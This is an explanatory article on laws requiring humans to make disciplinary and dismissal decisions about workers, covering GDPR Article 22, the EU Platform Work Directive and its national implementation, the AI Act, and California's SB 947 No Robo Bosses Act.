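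As of December 2026, the existing Article 22 remains in force. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after that, so they will miss the end-of-2026 deadline that EU leaders set for all such packages. A June draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed on data protection and online privacy.

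### Who enforces the ban

A worker can complain to a data protection authority for free, or sue. Non-profit groups can complain on a worker's behalf. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 22.

The best-known cases about work involve platforms. A complaint on behalf of French drivers led to the Dutch fine against Uber. Italy's authority investigated Foodinho on its own initiative. It also fined Deliveroo's Italian arm €2.5 million in 2021, partly over how the company's software assigned orders and shifts to couriers.

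Platforms may attract these cases because their use of automation is easier to notice. A driver whose account closes overnight has good reason to suspect a computer, whereas an employee who receives a letter from her manager may never hear about the score behind it. Employers must tell workers about solely automated decisions, but an employer that thinks a manager's signature keeps a decision from counting as solely automated will see no need to. An employee who still has her job may also be afraid to complain. The prohibition in SCHUFA helps because a regulator can act without naming a complainant, but regulators still have to find out about the practice.

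Cases also take years. The Uber fine came about four years after the last decision it covered. A fine goes to the state, so a driver who wants lost earnings has to bring a separate claim. A fine of hundreds of millions of euros gives other companies a reason to involve people in dismissals, but the delays make the ban a poor remedy for someone who needs next month's wages.

Even perfect enforcement of Article 22 would not change the demands on workers. If a manager at JFK8 examines each case properly before issuing a warning, Amazon complies, whether or not its limit on time off task is reasonable. The limit applies to everyone in the warehouse, and the company could have chosen it without using anyone's personal data, so it is not a decision about any particular worker.

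Other parts of the GDPR come closer to addressing the problem. They require employers to use data fairly and to collect no more than they need, and the French regulator relied on such rules when it fined Amazon for monitoring its warehouse workers. An employer that loses such a case may have to stop timing every pause, but it can still demand 600 envelopes an hour and count them at the end of the shift.

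## The European Union's rule that a human must close a platform worker's account

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company automate even a dismissal if the decision fits one of three exceptions. The EU has since adopted a stricter rule, with no exceptions, for people who work through platforms. Under Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision of "equivalent detriment".

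The directive applies to companies that organize paid work at a customer's request, at least partly through an app or website, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. The company can be based anywhere, as long as people do the work in the EU. About 43 million people there work through platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Most of the rules on automated systems protect self-employed people as well as employees, so a platform can't avoid those rules by calling its couriers freelancers.

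### "Taken by" and "not based solely on"

Under the GDPR, a worker first has to show that a decision was solely automated and that it affected her significantly. The company can then argue that automation was necessary for the contract. Article 10(5) removes both steps for account closures, leaving only the question of whether a person made the decision.

The directive also requires a person to decide before the platform locks the worker out. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision, it often requires a human only afterwards, if the worker objects. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts and can't show that a person would have made fewer mistakes, but it suggests that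 many people lose income while they wait for a correction.

Software may still support a decision to close an account. Article 11 requires written reasons when an automated system has "taken or supported" such a decision, which would make little sense if support were forbidden. A fraud model can therefore flag a driver and recommend closure, as long as a person makes the decision.

It is less clear how much that person must do, because Article 10(5) does not define "taken" and lacks the word "meaningful", which Britain put into its new law. The better reading is that someone who has not looked at a case, or could not refuse, has only carried out the software's decision. Regulators already interpret the GDPR's weaker wording this way, and the Amsterdam appeal court used similar reasoning to reject Uber's procedure, in which two employees had to agree. The directive's preamble presents the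 rule as an addition to the GDPR, so it would be odd if the same procedure satisfied it. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, however, a platform can still argue that an employee who clicks "close" on 300 accounts in an hour has taken 300 decisions.

### Fewer offers and lower pay

The preamble defines a restriction as any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to "work assignments". The definition sets no minimum length, so read literally it covers the ten-minute log-off that Uber imposed on London drivers who declined three trips in a row. A preamble is not binding by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles.

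A platform can also reduce a courier's work without restricting her access to the app. Suppose she normally receives 20 offers an evening, but after she declines several orders, the platform lowers her priority and she receives eight. Over 12 evenings she loses 144 offers, whereas she would have lost 60 in a three-day suspension. If "equivalent detriment" refers to the size of the loss, the lower priority is worse than the suspension, and a person should have made the decision.

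The platform would reply that nobody is entitled to a particular order, and that each offer is a separate, minor decision based on distance and demand. The directive's wording partly supports this argument. The preamble extends the right to an explanation to "a set of decisions" and even "the lack of a decision", but uses neither phrase when discussing decisions that only humans may take. *The Platform Work Directive*, Wray's (2026) guide for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), interprets "the lack of a decision" as covering a worker whom the platform quietly stops offering work. That worker could demand an explanation, but this doesn't mean that a person had to approve withholding each offer.

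Courts could distinguish penalties from ordinary matching. If a platform lowered a courier's priority for two weeks because she declined too many orders, that would count as restricting her account, and a person would have to decide on it. Software could still assign a pizza order to the nearest courier, because that would not restrict anyone's account.

The case for including pay is weaker. The directive's definition of automated decision-making systems mentions the pricing of individual assignments, so the drafters had pay in mind, yet Article 10(5) leaves it out. Article 10(5) also omits refusals to pay for completed work, although platforms must give written reasons for them under Article 11. A courier who loses a week's earnings could reasonably argue that the harm equals a week's suspension, but a driver who earns a little less on each trip would struggle to argue this. People at the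 company also chose the pricing formula.

### Which steps need a person

Most of the EU's graduated requirements for platforms call only for disclosure. The duties to disclose and explain apply to systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, so a platform can't avoid them by having an employee confirm the result. This closes a gap in the GDPR, under which a worker may lose her right to an explanation once a manager plays a meaningful part in the decision.

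| Step | Must a person decide? | What the platform must tell the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, recommend | No | The type of decision, if the system affects her at all |
| Assign, schedule | No, unless it restricts her access to work | The main factors and their relative importance, and an explanation on request |
| Score | No | What the system monitors and why, including customer ratings |
| Warn | Probably not, unless the warning also limits her account | An explanation on request, if software took or supported the decision |
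| Suspend, dismiss | Yes | Possible grounds in advance, and written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| Set pay | No for individual prices, arguable for refusing to pay | The main factors, and written reasons for refusing to pay |

Workers must receive the basic information by their first working day and again before the platform makes changes that affect their working conditions. Uber's drivers had to sue for similar details. Workers can also take their ratings to a competitor, which makes it a little easier to leave a platform that scores them badly.

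One article does bar platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. In principle, this could make a delivery deadline unlawful even if a manager had approved it. But the ban protects only people in an employment relationship, and the directive does not define undue pressure. Washington's labour department faced a similar problem when it tried to prove that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous.

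The directive also makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls its workers, national law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Using automated systems to organize the work is part of the evidence of control. A platform that manages people closely through an app is therefore more likely to be treated as their employer, which gives them whatever protection against dismissal employees have under national law.

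### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 forbids some uses of data whether a person or a system makes the final decision. A platform's automated systems may not process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while workers are neither working nor offering to work. The systems may not infer a worker's health, ethnicity, religion or union membership, or predict whether a worker will exercise rights such as the right to strike. A platform may compare a driver's face with a stored photograph of that driver to check identity, but may not search for the face in a database of many people.

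These bans apply from recruitment onward and cover any automated system that affects workers "in any manner". According to the preamble, they apply even if a worker consents, because workers often can't refuse without harming their position. Wray points out that none of the articles repeats this, so platforms may contest it.

A system can penalize strikers without inferring anything about them. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Bologna court's 2020 ruling against Deliveroo, whose software reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they were ill or on strike. Because such software only has to record absences, Article 7 might not cover it, although Article 10 requires platforms to correct systems that infringe workers' rights or carry a high risk of discrimination.

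### The people who oversee the software

Platforms must oversee their automated systems continuously and evaluate the systems' effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Platforms need enough staff for this, with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline staff for overriding a decision.

Wray reports that a European Commission expert group calls this oversight "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people monitor the system and step in when necessary. They can evaluate a representative sample of decisions. Sampling is realistic for dispatch and pricing, but it would not satisfy Article 10(5), which requires a person to decide each closure.

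The guarantees of training, authority and protection apply to people charged with "oversight and evaluation", while Article 10(5), on closing accounts, refers only to "a human being". A platform could therefore argue that the employee who closes accounts does a different job and needs neither special training nor protection. National laws could prevent this by giving the same guarantees to everyone who decides on closures. They could also limit the number of cases per hour, so that employees have time to find out whether they should refuse to close an account. The directive requires "sufficient human resources" but does not say how many cases one person may handle.

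### Reasons, review and a deadline that may come too early

A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and discuss it with a designated contact person who has the authority to clarify what happened. If the platform restricts, suspends or closes her account with the help of such a system, it must also send her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She or, where national law allows, her representative can then ask the platform to review the decision, and it must reply in writing within two weeks.

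If a decision infringed a worker's rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If it can no longer do so, it must offer compensation. If "the decision" means the original one, the correction can be due before the reply to a request for review. Suppose a platform closes a courier's account on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March. The reply is due by 24 March, but the correction was due by 15 March. National laws could avoid the problem by counting the time for correction from the request for review.

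Article 11 does not require a different employee to carry out the review, so the person who closed the account could confirm their own decision. It also excludes self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU law on online marketplaces. Article 10(5) still entitles them to have a person make the decision, but they must use the earlier law's complaint procedure to get reasons and a review.

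### Fines and proof

Data protection authorities enforce the rules on data, transparency and human decisions as far as those rules concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum. Courts can order platforms to hand over evidence, including confidential information. Unions and other bodies with a legitimate interest can take part in cases. If a worker loses an account after complaining and presents facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

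It will still be hard to prove that software closed an account. The directive does not require platforms to name the person who decided in the written reasons, or to record how long that person spent on the file. A regulator can demand a platform's records, but if the platform keeps none, the regulator has to infer what happened. In Amsterdam the lack of evidence counted against Uber, and national courts could apply the same reasoning to cases under the directive.

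### National law on 2 December 2026

Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had completed consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers an employment status. The original report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), adds that unions fear some governments will use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify reducing workers' general level of protection.

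The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company if their country hasn't written it into national law. If software closed their accounts on 3 December, a courier in Milan could invoke the new rule, but a courier in Berlin would have to rely on the GDPR and existing German law. German courts should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can.

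Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by 1 December, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the federal government for a bill and suggested that delivery platforms should employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a ban on subcontracting. Subcontracting complicates Article 10(5), because the platform's software may lock out a courier whose contract is with another firm. The directive requires equal protection for such workers, but governments must decide how the two companies share responsibility.

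German platforms may also have no works council to consult. *EU Platform Work Directive*, by Parekh and Bell of the law firm Littler, reports that in January 2026 the Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an establishment that can have its own council. The court reasoned that digital control does not replace the organizational leadership that German law requires. When software takes over a manager's work, workers can therefore lose a body that would have helped them challenge the software.

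Poland published a draft only in the autumn, after many months of waiting, according to Kowalik's *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* (2026), and then missed the deadline. France's labour minister had said in advance that France would miss it. The European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which last year fined Germany €34 million over its delay with a directive on whistleblowers.

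### Italy's decree

Italy's decree implementing the EU Platform Work Directive strengthens Article 10(5) in one respect and weakens it in another. The government gave the decree final approval on 28 October, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December. The July draft already covered self-employed workers and certain freelance collaborators as well as employees, according to Pala's *Italy publishes draft legislation implementing the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The final version also promotes collective agreements as the main way to settle pay, conditions and the use of rights over algorithms.

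If an automated system deactivates a worker's account, the decision is void, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026), though the directive itself does not specify this consequence. A void closure should have no legal effect, so a rider can argue that his account never closed and claim for the work he lost. This could help him more than fining the platform.

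But the decree also lets platforms deactivate accounts automatically for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud or blocking unauthorized access. This is a sensible compromise as policy, because a platform can stop a suspected fraud at once and a person has three days to examine it. It is harder to reconcile with the directive, which has no security exception and lets member states depart from its rules only in workers' favour. Locking out a thief who has stolen a rider's password protects the rider, so a court might not treat it as a decision against the rider. But Article 10(5) requires a human to make the decision to suspend a rider for suspected fraud.

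Sky TG24 gives Italy's fines as €3,000 to €10,000, rising to €60,000 if a breach affects at least 50 workers and concerns matters such as pay or dismissal. That maximum is €1,200 per worker if 50 are affected and €60 if 1,000 are. The Dutch fine against Uber was almost 14,000 times as large. Italy's fines would hardly deter a large platform if they were the only penalty, but the directive requires the GDPR's much higher ceiling to apply to breaches of Article 10. The Italian draft, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), also expressly kept GDPR fines for banned uses of data. The deterrent effect will depend largely on whether Italy's data protection authority, which has already fined Foodinho and Deliveroo, also pursues automated account closures.

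### Extending the rule to every workplace

An Amazon warehouse is not a platform under the directive, because its employees do not work at the request of individual customers through an app. Covering all employers would require a new proposal, and in December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission for a directive on algorithmic management in every workplace. Parliament wants humans to make decisions on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal and changes in pay. Including pay would go beyond the wording of Article 10(5). Parliament cannot propose EU laws, and the Commission may decline its request.

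The Commission would put any such rules in the Quality Jobs Act, a planned law on working conditions on which it has consulted unions and employers. As of 5 December 2026, it has not published the proposal but is expected to do so this month. It is not yet certain that the proposal will include a rule on who decides.

Wray's guide for the European Trade Union Confederation urges governments to extend the Platform Work Directive's rights over algorithms to all workers when they write their national laws, rather than wait for the Commission to act. Spain has already done part of this. A Spanish law aimed at delivery platforms introduced a duty to disclose how algorithms work, but Parekh and Bell report that the duty applies to any employer that uses algorithms or AI in employment decisions.

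BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes further legislation and argues that existing laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act already cover these systems. The laws do overlap, and employers gain nothing from assessing the same software three times. But neither the GDPR nor the AI Act unconditionally requires a person to make dismissal decisions. Such a requirement would also cost most employers little, and far less than having a person approve every shift or task, because dismissals are much rarer.

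Workers would have to wait in either case. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in late 2021, member states agreed to it at the third attempt in March 2024, and their deadline for putting it into national law came almost three years after that. On the same timetable, a directive proposed this month would not bind employers until the end of 2031.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act already covers all workplaces, but it regulates the AI systems and does not require people to make the decisions. It classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, promote or dismiss people, to monitor and evaluate their performance, or to assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Developers must design such systems so that a person can oversee and override them. Employers must assign that oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, and must tell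 workers that the system will be used on them.

An employer could meet these duties and still let the software dismiss workers while a supervisor watches and intervenes when something looks wrong. Only the GDPR or, for platforms, Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive could forbid this. The Directive also covers software that isn't AI, which the AI Act does not.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The directive's ban is broader for platform workers because it bars automated systems from processing any personal data about their emotional state, including conclusions drawn from typed messages.

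The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 (Stringhi 2026, in *Osservatorio 2 2026*), which postponed them for employment systems until December 2027. An employer that introduces an AI system to score its warehouse staff today therefore has almost a year before the Act requires it to appoint someone to oversee the system.

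## California's No Robo Bosses Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. California's rule on automated discipline and dismissal takes effect on 1 July 2027, five months before the AI Act's duties for workplace systems. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, counts it among the strongest AI protections for American workers but notes that hardly any others exist. Legislators amended the bill eight times before passing it, and most of the changes narrowed it.

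### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind SB 947, had already sent the governor a similar bill in 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) would have required employers to notify workers in writing at least 30 days before introducing an automated system for decisions about matters such as pay, hours, tasks or discipline. Employers would also have had to keep a list of these systems and tell job applicants if they used one in hiring.

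SB 7 barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer had to examine its output and any other relevant information. The bill covered contractors as well as employees. It also barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for automated employment decisions.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October because he considered its rules too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his objection to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. The notice requirement was broad enough that a café using a program to draft its rota would probably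 have had to notify its staff in writing, even if a manager changed half the shifts.

Newsom also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before he signed another law. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, these regulations take effect on 1 January 2027. Businesses will have to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including decisions about employment and contract work. People will be able to opt out unless the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer or meets certain other conditions. Many employers will then have to give a notice much like the one required by the bill Newsom vetoed.

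### Eight rounds of amendments

SB 947 contained no advance notice requirement when McNerney introduced it in February 2026, but in other ways it was stricter than SB 7. An employer had to investigate whenever a system merely assisted with a sanction, and workers could sue. The legislature's published versions show how this changed:

| Subject | Bill in February 2026 | Signed law | Date of change |
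|---|---|---|---|
| When a human must review | A system assists the decision | The employer primarily relies on a system | 22 April |
| What the reviewer must do | Conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information | "Corroborate" the decision | 21 August |
| People covered by the review rule | Employees and contractors | Employees | 21 August |
| Sanctions covered | Discipline, termination and deactivation | Discipline and termination | 21 August |
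| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned | No general ban | Narrowed 14 May, removed 21 August |
| Setting pay from individual data | Restricted | No rule | 16 June |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | No rule | 16 June |
| Workers' right to sue | Yes | No | 16 June |
| Workers' access to their data | A copy of the last 12 months | A description | 21 August |
| Who must prove reliance | No special rule | The employer, once someone shows it used a system | 21 August |

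The change from "assists" to "primarily relies" probably removed more reviews than any other change. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people in a year, and a score plays some part in 90 cases but is the main reason in only 30. The February bill would have required 90 investigations, whereas the law requires 30 reviews. The broader wording was hard to defend in full, because a manager who glanced at an automated attendance summary would have had to open an investigation. But under that wording, nobody would have needed to work out how much the manager had relied on the summary.

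Dropping contractors from the bill excluded the workers for whom there is the most evidence of automated dismissal. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash opposed the bill. Its definition of "employ" is still broad and includes permitting someone to work, so a worker misclassified as a contractor could argue that the law covers her. That argument is harder for many drivers because Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, lets app companies treat them as contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects self-employed drivers from automated account closures, while in California their protection comes mainly from the privacy regulations and any ordinances that cities pass. SB 947 expressly allows cities to give covered employees more protection.

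The original ban on prediction was too broad. It covered any system that "predicts, infers, or modifies" a worker's behaviour, which could have included a navigation app that reroutes a driver. In May legislators limited the ban to predictions that an employer intends to use in employment decisions, and in August they deleted it. Employers still may not "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights. Until July this clause read "predict or take". The Assembly Judiciary Committee called the new wording a clarification, but it makes a practical difference. The Privacy Committee describes a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index" that identifies workplaces where staff may organize. Under the final wording, an employer that buys such an index breaches this clause only if it then acts against the workers.

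On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law limits what employers may measure, whether a person or an AI system makes the decisions.

Some changes favoured employers, but the signed law is stronger than SB 7 in two respects. An employer may not use an output that it cannot corroborate, and it must prove its case in enforcement proceedings. The Assembly passed the final version by 53 votes to 14, and the Senate by 28 to 10.

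### Which software counts

The signed text of SB 947 defines an automated decision system (ADS) as a computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The definition covers only processes whose output assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people.

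A formula that ranks warehouse workers by idle minutes probably counts as data analytics, even if it uses no machine learning. But the Act's definition excludes calculators, databases, spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software and tools that manage identity and access. An employer could argue that software that only adds up idle minutes is a calculator with a database. A court should reject this argument if the software also marks workers for a warning, because the mark is a classification.

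The exclusion for access tools may cause more trouble. One of McNerney's main examples was Ibrahim Diallo, a software developer in Los Angeles, whose story the Senate's privacy committee retells from a BBC report. A manager who had been laid off failed to renew Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system then treated Diallo as a former worker and sent out a chain of orders that disabled his pass, closed his accounts and had him escorted from the building. His managers didn't know why and could not stop it. He returned after three weeks and was not paid for the time he missed.

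SB 947 might not have helped him. The software acted on an expired date, which is hardly statistical modelling or data analytics, and much of what it did was withdraw access. He may also have been a contractor. Legislators could have covered his case by applying the rule to any software that ends someone's work, however simple.

### What the reviewer has to check

Section 1522(b) forbids an employer from relying solely on an ADS for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on an ADS must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Section 1522(c) bars the employer from using the output if nobody can corroborate it, or if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

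The reviewer may use personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. The reviewer may instead use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output". For example, if a system reports that a warehouse worker was idle for 40 minutes, the reviewer could open the scanner log and find gaps that add up to 40 minutes. The log supports the output, so the employer has arguably complied, even if the scanner was broken and the log contains the same mistake.

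Checking the original data can still reveal that the software added wrongly or confused two employees, but not that a sensor was faulty, an employee had a good excuse or a target was unreasonable. In June the Judiciary Committee expected that employers would have to produce "some other piece of evidence" beyond the system's output. That reading is much harder to defend under the August wording, which allows the evidence to be the system's own input.

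The law also doesn't require the reviewer to have training, a minimum amount of time or the authority to stop a dismissal. It forbids retaliation against employees who help enforce it. A reviewer who lost her job for refusing to corroborate a score could try to rely on that protection, but the text does not mention reviewers. Legislators could fix most of these problems with one sentence requiring evidence from outside the system and giving the employee a chance to respond before the decision.

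### The notice and the burden of proof

An employer that relied primarily on an ADS must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must be in plain language and must tell the employee four things:

- The employer relied primarily on an ADS.
- A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.
- The employee can contact a named or otherwise identified person for more information, and can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.
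- The employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

The notice need not include the score or the reasons for the decision. Until August, an employee who asked for her data would also have received the system's output, the corroborating evidence, the name of the software and its vendor, and any completed impact assessment. She will now receive a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. That may be enough for her to spot an error, such as a wrong date, but not to learn how much it affected the decision.

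As with the GDPR's duty to inform workers, the employer itself decides whether it owes a notice. If it concludes that it did not rely primarily on the system, the employee may never learn that the system was involved.

Section 1526.1(c) partly makes up for this by reversing the burden of proof. Once an enforcement agency shows that an employer used an ADS for a sanction, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This makes sense because the employer knows how it reached the decision. An employer without notes from its reviewers would risk losing, as Uber did in Amsterdam, so employers have a reason to keep records that the law does not otherwise require.

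The section appears to contain a drafting mistake. The burden shifts when an employer has used an ADS for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", although legislators removed deactivation from the main rule and the phrase omits termination. An employer could argue that the burden never shifts in dismissal cases. The better reading is that it does, because the same sentence later requires proof about the "disciplinary or termination decision". The Senate's floor analysis also describes the section as covering termination.

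Unionized workplaces can opt out of the whole law if their collective agreement clearly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management", which the law does not define. A strong union could use the waiver to obtain something better, such as a limit on targets, but a weak one might accept a vague promise.

### Three test cases

Suppose a call centre's software sends a manager a list of the 12 lowest scorers every Monday and recommends a warning for each. She signs all 12 warnings in five minutes. The warnings are unlawful because the employer relied primarily on the scores and she corroborated nothing. This is true even if the employer did not rely solely on the software, as it could argue because she signed. The Judiciary Committee gives that argument some support in its analysis, where it assumes that a human will interpret the output unless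 the system can impose the sanction by itself.

The employer could correct this easily. If she spent a minute on each name and checked that the call records matched the score, the company would have a good argument that it had complied. The review would take her 12 minutes instead of five, and she would probably sign the same warnings.

Suppose another manager reads an employee's file before seeing any software score. He finds three complaints and two missed deadlines, speaks to the employee and decides to dismiss her. He then opens the software, which gives her a low score. The company did not rely primarily on the software, so it doesn't have to corroborate the score or send her a notice. This is the right result because he would have dismissed her without the score.

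SB 947 applies when a manager relies on software in making a dismissal decision, but it is unclear whether that includes relying on it to choose whom to investigate. For example, 40 employees might have equally poor files, but the manager opens only the five that the software flagged and dismisses all five. Each dismissal rests on real evidence, but the software determined which employees lost their jobs.

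In the third case, a shop's scheduling system cuts a cashier from 30 hours a week to 18 because it predicts that she will sell less than her colleagues. At $20 an hour, she loses $240 a week, or $12,480 a year. Nobody has dismissed her or issued a warning, so the rule on human review probably does not apply. Because the law does not define "disciplinary", she could argue that the cut was a punishment for poor sales, but the shop would reply that it was matching staff to demand.

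The February bill would have given her a better claim, because its ban on predicting behaviour had no exception for schedules. Under the signed law, she has a claim mainly if the system did something that SB 947 forbids for every kind of decision, such as inferring that she was pregnant or breaking another employment law. The ban on breaking other laws also covers a system that enforces warehouse quotas that AB 701 prohibits.

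### What a violation costs

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, such as the attorney general and district attorneys, can enforce the law. Until August the bill said the commissioner "shall" enforce it, but the signed version says "may". The penalty is $500 per violation.

Amazon dismissed roughly 300 people in Baltimore. If a Californian employer unlawfully dismissed 300 employees, the penalties would total $150,000, or $300,000 if the missing review and the missing notice counted as separate violations, which the law doesn't settle. A human reviewer who costs $50 an hour could spend ten hours on each case before the review cost more than a single $500 penalty. If the state caught only one unlawful dismissal in ten, the expected penalty per dismissal would be $50, the cost of one hour of the reviewer's time.

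The other remedies could matter much more. During an investigation, the commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the existing situation, which might keep someone in her job. In a civil case, the commissioner or a prosecutor can ask for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees. The Judiciary Committee suggested that McNerney reconsider punitive damages, but they stayed in the law, so a large employer can't assume that its 300 dismissals will cost only $150,000. However, the law does not expressly entitle an unlawfully dismissed employee to her job back or to lost wages, and legislators deleted the clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

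Employees may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them bring claims on the state's behalf for many violations of the Labor Code. SB 947 is now part of that code but does not mention the act, and the Judiciary Committee assumed that only the commissioner and prosecutors could sue, so a court may have to decide whether employees can.

The commissioner's office will have to be selective. It expected as many as 4,000 complaints a year and estimated that investigating an additional 285 cases would cost about $5.1 million. That is almost $18,000 per case, about 36 times the penalty for one violation. The office made these estimates before legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the number of complaints may be lower. The Judiciary Committee expected the authorities to pursue only the most egregious cases, so a case against a large employer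 with a faulty system is much more likely than one on behalf of a single shop assistant.

### The unions and the Chamber of Commerce

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, arguing that human oversight would prevent "abuse and mistakes" while leaving employers free to use productive technology. The federation (2026) declared victory when Newsom signed it. Its argument is convincing for mistakes that a reviewer can find in a file, but weaker for the injuries and skipped toilet breaks at Amazon that the federation also cited, because SB 947 sets no limit on work targets.

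The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill would raise costs, expose even the smallest employers to lawsuits and discourage tools that can reduce bias. The law has no exemption for small firms, so a restaurant with six employees must follow the same procedure as Amazon. But a restaurant rarely dismisses anyone primarily because of a score, and when it does, someone can check the records in a few minutes.

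Some employers use software because supervisors can't watch every worker, and there may be no independent evidence of what those workers did. The Chamber objected that under the earlier wording, these employers could never have used the software's output for discipline. The August amendment addresses this objection by letting them corroborate the output with the software's own data. But it goes further than necessary, because a reviewer could at least have asked the worker what happened.

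The argument about bias is harder to settle. An employee might fare worse under a manager who dislikes her than under a scoring system, and the Judiciary Committee conceded that people could turn out to be more biased than software. SB 947 does not stop an employer from using a score to check a manager's judgement. It does not address prejudiced dismissals made without a score, but discrimination law already forbids those.

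### When the vendor made the mistake

SB 947 places its duties on employers, but many of them buy their software from a vendor and cannot inspect how it works. Suppose a vendor's update wrongly counts approved medical leave as absence, and 200 employers each dismiss two people because of the error. If every reviewer checks the score against the vendor's own attendance data, all 200 employers may have complied with the rule on review, although 400 people have lost their jobs. SB 947 does not require the vendor to correct the data or warn its customers.

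There is a good case for making vendors liable for errors like this. Only the vendor can find the fault once and fix it for everyone, and a regulator could bring one case instead of 200. A vendor could fairly object that it does not choose the dismissal threshold or control whether a manager reads the file. Legislators could make the vendor liable for wrong data and misleading claims about accuracy, and the employer liable for how it uses the score.

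The definition of "employer" includes anyone who indirectly controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions. This might cover a vendor that ran a company's schedules, but probably not one that only supplied a score. A separate bill, AB 1018, would have regulated developers of automated systems as well as the organizations that use them, but it stalled in the Senate. Legislators also removed the vendor's name from the information that employees can request, which made it harder for 400 people in different companies to discover that they had the same problem.

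### The federal threat

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, but a court could find that a state law conflicts with federal law, and Congress could override state laws by statute. Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, contrasts California's laws with a White House meeting at which, according to Trump, AI executives made a "morally binding" agreement on safety. An employee could not use such an agreement to contest her dismissal.

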